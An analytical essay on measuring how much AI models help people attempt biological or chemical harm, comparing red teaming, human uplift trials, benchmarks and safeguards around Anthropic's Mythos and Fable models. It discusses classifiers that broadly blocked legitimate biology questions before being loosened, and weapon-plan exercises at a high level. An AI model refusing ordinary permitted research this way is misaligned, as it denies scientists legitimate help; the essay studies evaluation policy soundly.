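The Mythos Preview results show why developers should pair red teaming with a trial. Experts working with the model consistently produced catastrophic scenarios that were largely feasible. Anthropic then gave biologists with PhDs the model and the same kind of task, and none of them produced a plan without critical gaps. The experts' better plans therefore probably owed much to what they already knew. If Anthropic had relied on red teaming alone, it could have overestimated how much the model contributed.

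Mythos 5 was harder to judge. The most important evidence that it might cross the threshold came from the crop-disease exercise, in which two teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Experts also called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have hired a specialist consultant to do. In an automated test about harmless viruses, it handled misleading data well, although such data had confused earlier models.

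However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to overcomplicate designs and sometimes carried out plans even after finding a flaw in them. Anthropic also put less weight on the impressive results because, in its experience, AI does less well in real work than in tests, and because people need considerable skill in both science and AI to get the best from a model.

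These reasons are plausible, but they are the least tested part of the argument. Anthropic has seen the gap between tests and real work mainly in software engineering and only believes that it extends to biology. A long trial with scientists could test whether it does and show how quickly people acquire the skill they need.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 by weighing strengths against weaknesses, and gave no ratio or score that would have changed its conclusion. It had registered a threshold ratio of 2 for its virology trial in 2025, but that played no part because the company didn't repeat the trial for Mythos 5. The groups were so small that a single number would have been a poor basis for the decision. But without one, readers can't tell how much stronger the evidence would have had to be.

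Anthropic did not choose its safeguards on the basis of this judgement either. Although it concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, it gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. It still considered the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

### The Mythos 5.1 judgement and its critics

In September, Anthropic found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 but concluded that the model did not cross CB-2. Its summary of the finding did not repeat its June warning that the judgement was much less clear than before.

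The new evidence from experts gave some support for this. The experts rated how much the model helped from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time, and no expert gave it a 4. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same as Mythos 5 or lower.

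Two of the three chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was as helpful as Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a score of 0. With so few chemists, Anthropic's assessment of the chemical risk depends heavily on whom it happened to recruit.

Anthropic also repeated the crop-disease exercise with two specialist teams and three teams without a specialist. The specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Both results are compatible with the model making up for most of a missing specialist's knowledge in this task. With five or six teams, the change since June could easily be chance.

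As in June, every team used the model, so the exercise lacked the comparison the new definition requires. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but they did not attempt it that way.

Independent reviewers who assessed the public evidence in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The company may have relied on fewer than ten experts, and it published no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although outside groups had examined some other risks. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to consult more experts and give a third party access to the unpublished data. They also warned that slow tests that need expert graders may become impractical or outdated as models improve faster.

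The reviewers also questioned a sequence-design test in which Anthropic compares its models with 57 skilled people, who could spend two to three hours on it. The models had two hours of computing and a limit of a million tokens, which the reviewers valued at well below the cost of the people's time. A larger budget might have produced better scores. Better scores would strengthen the case that Mythos 5.1 is good at this kind of design, but it already matched the top performers. They would not undermine Anthropic's main argument, that the model lacks new ideas and good judgement.

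### What other developers publish

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two kinds of tests. "Scalable evaluations" are automated and can run on every important version of a model. "Deep dives" are slower investigations, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, that check whether the automated results are correct. This division is sensible, but a deep dive that takes a year can't check a decision OpenAI has to make this month. In the meantime, the company can apply safeguards before it knows whether they are necessary, as it did with ChatGPT agent.

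Few developers publish human uplift trials of their own models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found a trial from Anthropic but none from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The comparison evidently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, and other companies may have published trials since. Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI helped with Active Site's trial, but that trial didn't measure any one company's models separately.

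When developers do publish results, they often leave out basic details. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a reporting standard. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on human uplift studies in an appendix. Developers following it should explain which threat a test concerns, how they built and graded the test, which version of the model they used and how uncertain the scores are. If they compare the model with people, they should also describe those people and how they recruited them.

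Several of its requirements are relevant to decisions made without a finished trial. Developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they registered these criteria in advance. They should also report how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body such as a government AI institute can check them and vouch for the report.

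If Anthropic had applied these requirements to its exercises with people, readers would know what result would have put Mythos 5 over the threshold, and might know whether anyone at the company thought the model had already crossed it. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a test that was too small or too easy to support its conclusion.

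### Does precaution make trials unnecessary?

The main objection to applying strong safeguards to every capable model, which might make trials unnecessary, is that safeguards also block legitimate work. Fable 5's classifiers were so broad at first that the commentator thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic had prioritized catching dangerous requests so that it could launch the model sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise later.

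Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that by August Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests its classifiers blocked by about 85%. If Anthropic was right that this was safe, most of the original blocks had not protected anyone.

Fable 5 continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, including virology and toxicology, so researchers who develop vaccines or study poisons are among those most affected. Life scientists can apply to Anthropic for a version with fewer restrictions, but small or little-known laboratories may find it harder to prove they should have it.

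Intentions are hard to judge from a conversation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude in May 2026 on a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Such research can also help with vaccines. Anthropic could not always tell which purpose a project served, and it blocked the work without waiting to be certain. It became more concerned about this project after finding signs that the research was for a military body.

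Unlike benchmarks, a trial can show which kinds of help make a difference, though it can't reveal anyone's intentions. If a model greatly improves people's results on one type of task and barely affects another, the developer can focus on blocking help with the first.

Trials can also show whether a precaution was stricter than necessary. Active Site's trial results appeared about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial. The trial found no clear benefit for novices on the core tasks, but it was too small to prove that the safeguards were unnecessary. A larger trial with the same result would have been a good reason to relax them.

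That would not justify relaxing them on newer models. In a September 2026 report quoted in WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic says its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping sophisticated users with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

Safeguards on a company's own service also do nothing once someone has stolen the model. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, though it doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority. To decide how much to spend on preventing theft, and whether to build a still more capable model before its security improves, the company needs to know how much the unprotected model would help whoever stole it. A developer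 that plans to let anyone download its model needs the same information, because users can remove the safeguards. In both cases, a developer that assumes the worst still doesn't know how much harm the model could enable.

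## How could trials be made to serve release decisions?

None of the main proposals would let a full laboratory trial finish in the few weeks before a release. Most are instead meant to make each trial useful for models released later. Researchers could run trials on a regular schedule, or keep one trial open and add models as they appear. Between results, developers would rely on quicker tests and safeguards they had already built. This approach works much better for models that stay on a company's own computers than for models anyone can download.

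### Trials every six months

In a February 2026 article for METR, Luca Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, separately from any release. Developers would still run benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would help them interpret the scores. A single trial could cover several models, which he considers more efficient than running one for each release.

The results would still be old when they were published. Active Site published 237 days, or about eight months, after its participants started work. If a new trial started every six months and took as long, the latest published results would cover models chosen between eight and 14 months earlier. The stage after the laboratory work ended took 180 of the 237 days. If the team cut it to 60 days, the range would fall to between four and ten months.

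Righetti thinks a gap of this kind, with a few months of higher risk, may be tolerable if few people are likely to misuse the model and the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards. He doesn't think the proposal works if the stakes are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

### When a benchmark can replace a trial

Medicine has long made this kind of substitution. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) notes that some trials measure a surrogate outcome because the real one would be too expensive or even impossible to measure. Researchers testing a blood-pressure drug, for example, may measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes.

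A surrogate can fail even if it predicts the real outcome well among patients. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. An American trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 people taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

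A benchmark can replace a trial only if a rise in the score from one model to the next predicts a rise in how many people succeed. It is not enough that good models score well and are also helpful. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that developers and researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real-world results they are supposed to represent.

Checking whether benchmark scores predict human success would take several trials. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Two uplift trials a year, each giving participants a selection of models, would provide only two comparisons a year between benchmark scores and human success. Results from existing trials can't easily be added to these. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* points out that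 those trials define non-experts differently, give their control groups different resources and score results differently.

Each comparison would also be imprecise. If Active Site repeated its trial with new models and got the same result in the control arm, the AI arm would need about 20 successes, up from four, for the change in uplift to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. Cell culture would give a more precise comparison because far more people succeed at it, but it is also the task where the older models already seemed to help.

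Trials could be used to check even benchmarks on which models already beat experts. The latest models still miss about 40% of the questions on SecureBio's virology test, according to the Hindustan Times, and trials could show whether raising the score from 60% to 80% makes any difference to novices.

A more basic difficulty is that a benchmark averages over many questions, while one wrong decision can ruin a laboratory procedure. In Active Site's cloning task, about half of the people in the AI arm who requested materials had a design that could not work. A new model that corrected this one mistake might help many more people succeed but score only slightly higher on a broad benchmark, while another might gain ten points on questions that don't affect whether anyone finishes.

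Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest building benchmarks from large uplift studies. Researchers could watch where people fail, turn those moments into test questions and run the questions on every new model. The scores should predict human success better than a general biology exam does, at least on the tasks people attempted in the study.

Some newer benchmarks are closer to everyday laboratory work. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) describes BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released on 6 November with the biotechnology company Ligo. Its 100 tasks come from real experiments, and the model has to interpret material such as microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. A novice could use help interpreting such material when an experiment fails. But the benchmark supplies the images, and about 40% of participants in the AI arm of Active Site's trial apparently never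 uploaded one. A model with a better score would not have helped those participants unless they changed how they used it.

### A trial that stays open

Righetti also mentions a "continuous" trial, which would recruit new participants as new models came out. He suggests it for a period when decision-makers need constant evidence. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops benchmarks, thinks such a period may be near. He predicts in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI and biology will have a "Mythos moment" within a year, comparable to the alarm over the Mythos model's hacking abilities.

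Medicine has a similar design, the platform trial, in which researchers can add or drop treatments while the trial continues under the same rules. The best-known example is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for COVID-19. The first patient enrolled on 19 March 2020, and 89 days later the researchers announced that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. Among the 2,104 patients assigned to the drug, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care.

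RECOVERY was fast mainly because it had so many patients. They were already in hospital, many hospitals could enrol them at once, and the main outcome was whether they were alive four weeks later. An uplift trial has to find its participants, pay them and give each one a place in a laboratory for weeks. Keeping a trial open would save the time spent designing tasks, getting approval and training staff, but it would not provide thousands of participants.

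The table shows what a rolling trial could detect if a group of 100 people started every two months, with 50 in each arm. The calculation uses a 6.6% success rate in the control arm, the rate in Active Site's trial, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The figures come from the sample-size formula, and an exact test would need somewhat larger effects.

| Groups completed | Months of laboratory work | People per arm | Lowest success rate with AI it could reliably detect |
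|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 24% |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 150 | 15.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 250 | 13% |

A single group could therefore reveal a dramatic change, such as a rise to 30%, in two months plus analysis time. Detecting a doubling would take about ten months. By then, at the pace of 2026, Anthropic alone might have released three or four models more capable than the one the first group used. The combined result would be the average effect of all the models participants had used, which would help track overall risk but not decide whether to release any one of them.

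Recruiting a control arm once and comparing every later group with it would be risky, though it would save money, because people and conditions change. Later recruits might be more skilled, better videos might appear online, or earlier participants might describe the tasks to friends. Suppose the unaided success rate rises from 6.6% to 10% over a year as a result, and 12% of a new AI group succeeds. AI would seem to have nearly doubled the success rate if the new group were compared with the original controls, when it had raised the rate by only a fifth compared with people recruited at the same time.

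Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug joins a platform trial late. The safest solution is to keep assigning new people to the control arm and compare participants only with others who joined at about the same time. Researchers can then combine the comparisons from different groups. The example above therefore has 50 controls in every group, even though they account for half the cost.

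A rolling trial would also produce more false alarms. If researchers tested a new model every two months and none of the models helped, a one-sided 5% test could give at least one false alarm in up to 26% of years. They could use a stricter test, but would then need more people to detect a real effect. A reasonable compromise would be to add temporary safeguards after one group's alarming result and assign the next group to the same model.

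The organisers would have to decide whether to let participants use several models. McCaslin and colleagues note that access to several can improve people's results, because they can ask one model to check another's work. Someone determined to misuse AI may do the same, but a developer deciding whether to release its own model would learn little from such a trial. The training would also need regular updates, since most people interviewed for McCaslin and colleagues' standard thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should know how to use AI well.

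At Active Site's cost per participant, six groups of 100 people a year would cost about $7.4 million, or less if the organisers reused Active Site's tasks. Staff would have to run eight-week sessions almost without a break.

### Asking new models old questions

Researchers can test a new model much faster by reusing transcripts from earlier trials. They can give the model a participant's conversation up to and including a question, then check whether its answer is better than the one the participant received. They already know which answers led people astray, and they can repeat the test within hours of getting a new model. The questions are also more realistic than those in most benchmarks, because they include the vague and badly worded messages that novices write.

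Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes. Such comparisons can show that an old trial result no longer applies, long before a new trial could.

However, a transcript can't show how a person would have responded to a better answer than the one they got. The participant might have ignored it, misunderstood it or made a different mistake the next day. After one improved answer, the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer make sense, so researchers can't just continue with the next question. They could have another language model play the participant, but in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated users did better than real people.

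In the cloning task, uplift depends heavily on how many people follow the model's advice. Suppose a new model gives the right advice to 28 of the 31 people whose final design could not have worked. If all 28 follow it and then succeed as often as those who already had a workable design, about 24 people finish the task instead of 12, an uplift of about 1.7 times compared with the control arm. If only a third of them follow it, about 16 people finish, an uplift of about 1.1 times. We can't learn from replaying the transcripts which result is more likely.

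A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a new model gives the same wrong advice as the old one, most novices will probably still fail at that step. A good result shows only that one obstacle may be gone, which is a reason to test the model with people.

### Short trials before a release

Researchers could do this without repeating the whole eight weeks. Choosing a cloning design involves no laboratory work, so new volunteers could attempt just that step, some using a 2025 model and others a new one. In Active Site's AI arm, 38% of people reached a workable design. If newer models raised this to 75%, a trial with about 19 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it might take only a few days. Combined with transcripts, the trial would show whether better advice reaches people, but not whether they could carry out the design.

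Amazon has already used a short written-task trial to inform decisions before a release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the trial, in which three groups of non-experts wrote attack plans. Two groups took part only on the first day, one with the model and one without it. The third worked without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

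This design measures help with writing a plan from scratch and with improving an existing one. Amazon defined "material improvement" in advance and found it only for radiological weapons. Some plans in other areas received expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but the improvement over ordinary tools did not meet the standard. Without a comparison group and a predefined standard, those ratings could have been mistaken for evidence of a large effect.

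The estimate for revised plans is less convincing. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from having more time. Asking some of the control group to return for a second day would fix this with little extra effort.

### Safeguards ready before the result

Righetti distinguishes between when a company should start developing safeguards and when it needs them to work reliably. A company that introduces safeguards before a trial finds a serious risk can test them under pressure and learn from customers which harmless requests they block. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports this, since the company sharply cut the number of blocked biology requests within months.

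A developer should also decide in advance which result would make it act. Otherwise, it could dismiss an inconvenient finding by arguing about the tasks or the participants. For example, a developer could agree to strengthen its safeguards if a trial found that AI raised the share of people completing the core tasks by at least 15 percentage points. Righetti uses an uplift of that size as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret, because Active Site has established how often novices succeed without AI.

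This rule would often fail, even though it looks strict. If the true increase in success rate were exactly 15 points, the measured increase would fall below 15 about half the time by chance. With about 76 people in each arm, the 95% interval would extend roughly 11 points in either direction, so a trial could measure a true increase of 20 points as only 12.

It would be safer to keep strong safeguards unless the upper end of the interval is below 15 points. An uncertain result would then keep the safeguards in place, and a developer that wanted to loosen them would have a reason to pay for a larger trial. Active Site's result would have passed, because its interval ended at about 7 points, though only for mid-2025 models and the tasks in the trial. A trial with 50 people in each arm would pass roughly three times in four if the model made no difference.

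Until a trial's results are in, developers can limit who gets the most capable version of a model. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have programmes to vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and that they monitor how accounts behave. A company could give the most capable version only to approved users while a trial was running, and expand access if the results were reassuring. The results would determine how quickly access widened, and the company could still release a protected version on its normal schedule.

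### When a release can't be undone

These arrangements depend on the developer being able to change its decision after release, which it can do if the model runs only on its own computers. Even then, it can't take back the help people have already received. Someone who saved a useful set of instructions in March will still have it when a trial's results arrive in November. But the developer can prevent further help, which matters most for long projects that need repeated advice.

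If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models are "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", according to Transformer. If a trial reveals a serious danger after such a release, governments can use the warning to prepare, but the developer can't recall the model.

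A developer of an open-weight model therefore needs the evidence before releasing the weights. It could first offer the model as an online service, run a trial on it, and publish the weights only if the result is acceptable. This would delay the open release by months and could put the developer behind its rivals. But researchers and businesses could use the model in the meantime, so it would inconvenience them less than delaying the whole release.

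Trials of closed models could also give early warning of what open models will be able to do. If open models reach the same level a year later, a trial that takes eight months will finish before an equally capable open model exists. Slow trials would then be more useful for decisions about open models than for decisions about the closed models they tested. But this depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and AISI found that the gap had narrowed considerably by the end of 2025. It also assumes that the open model is similar to the closed one. Someone could train an open model further on biology, and novices might then get more help from it than the trial suggested.

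### Who would pay for and run the trials?

Two trials a year at Active Site's cost would come to $3.8 million. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their money or that government institutes could run the trials. If six companies shared the cost, each would pay about $630,000 a year. Sharing makes sense because companies can learn something about the risks of their own models from a rival's trial of a similar model, which gives each company a reason to let another pay. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund Active Site's trial, is an obvious body to collect the money.

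Regular funding would also let a team keep its staff between trials. But companies would be paying for evidence that might lead to restrictions on their own products. They could reduce this conflict of interest by committing several years of funding in advance and letting someone else choose the tasks and decide whether to publish.

A government institute would be more independent and might find it easier to handle secret results and unreleased models. AISI has already studied novices in the laboratory. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the institute will receive another £120 million for its testing and research. Even the $7.4 million rolling trial would use only a small part of that sum each year.

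The new UK AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, seems a less likely home for trials, at least at first. According to *Great Britain* in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will start with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The article doesn't mention human trials, although the lab's broader mission includes understanding biological threats, which could cover them. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government wants philanthropists to contribute as well.

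Much of the labs' announced support also couldn't cover the main costs of an uplift trial, which are people, laboratory space and materials. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million consists of model credits, access and technical support. These commitments could help, since a trial needs access to models, but the money for its main costs would have to come from the government's £100 million or from other donors.

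The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could run or commission trials. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to decide first which biological outcomes would be worst, then identify the AI capabilities that could contribute to them and design tests for those capabilities. If CAISI followed this advice, it would have to ask whether another trial of novices was the best use of its money.

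### Novices or experts?

One reason to study experts instead of novices is that experts are likely to benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If governments wait until novices succeed in the laboratory, AI may already have been helping trained people for years. Another reason is that past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included scientists, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

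The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. For example, if one person in a million would attempt a biological attack, a country with 300 million novices and 200,000 biologists with PhDs would have an average of 300 potential attackers among the novices and 0.2 among the biologists. If AI raised the novices' chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.3, compared with 0.04 if it raised the biologists' chance by 20 points.

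This favours novice trials, but the conclusion depends on guesses. If an expert's weapon would kill ten times as many people as a novice's, the two groups would add about the same harm. The example also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, and that novices have some chance of completing every stage. The number of novices doesn't matter if AI can't yet get them through the hardest stage.

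Righetti thinks the novice trial is somewhat relevant to other threats, because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. This correlation is a reason to expect a model that improves at one kind of biology to improve at another. It doesn't show that experts and novices benefit equally, because how much a model helps someone depends on what they already know.

Trials could also recruit from the large group between novices and leading experts, such as people with biology degrees and some laboratory experience. They are easier to recruit than senior scientists and could attempt the tasks Active Site has already developed. More of them than novices would probably succeed without AI, so the trial would need fewer participants. If 30% completed the core tasks unaided, detecting a rise to 50% would take about 71 people per arm, compared with about 250 per arm to detect a doubling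 from 6.6% among novices. This seems the best next use of the existing laboratory design, alongside a repeat of the novice trial with current models.

To test whether AI helps experts invent something new, researchers could use a crossover design, in which each expert works on two similar problems, one with AI and one without. Half would use AI on the first problem and half on the second. Comparing each expert's two scores removes much of the variation that comes from differences in ability, such as those between a recent graduate and a professor. If the scores on the two problems had a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial would need only a fifth as many participants as one with separate groups.

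In this design, experts who use AI on the first problem may learn something that helps them with the second, which would make AI look less useful. Researchers would also need two harmless problems of equal difficulty, and independent experts would still have to judge the answers. Researchers can study these difficulties in small pilots now, and a pilot with 20 experts would cost far less than a full trial that turned out to have the wrong tasks.
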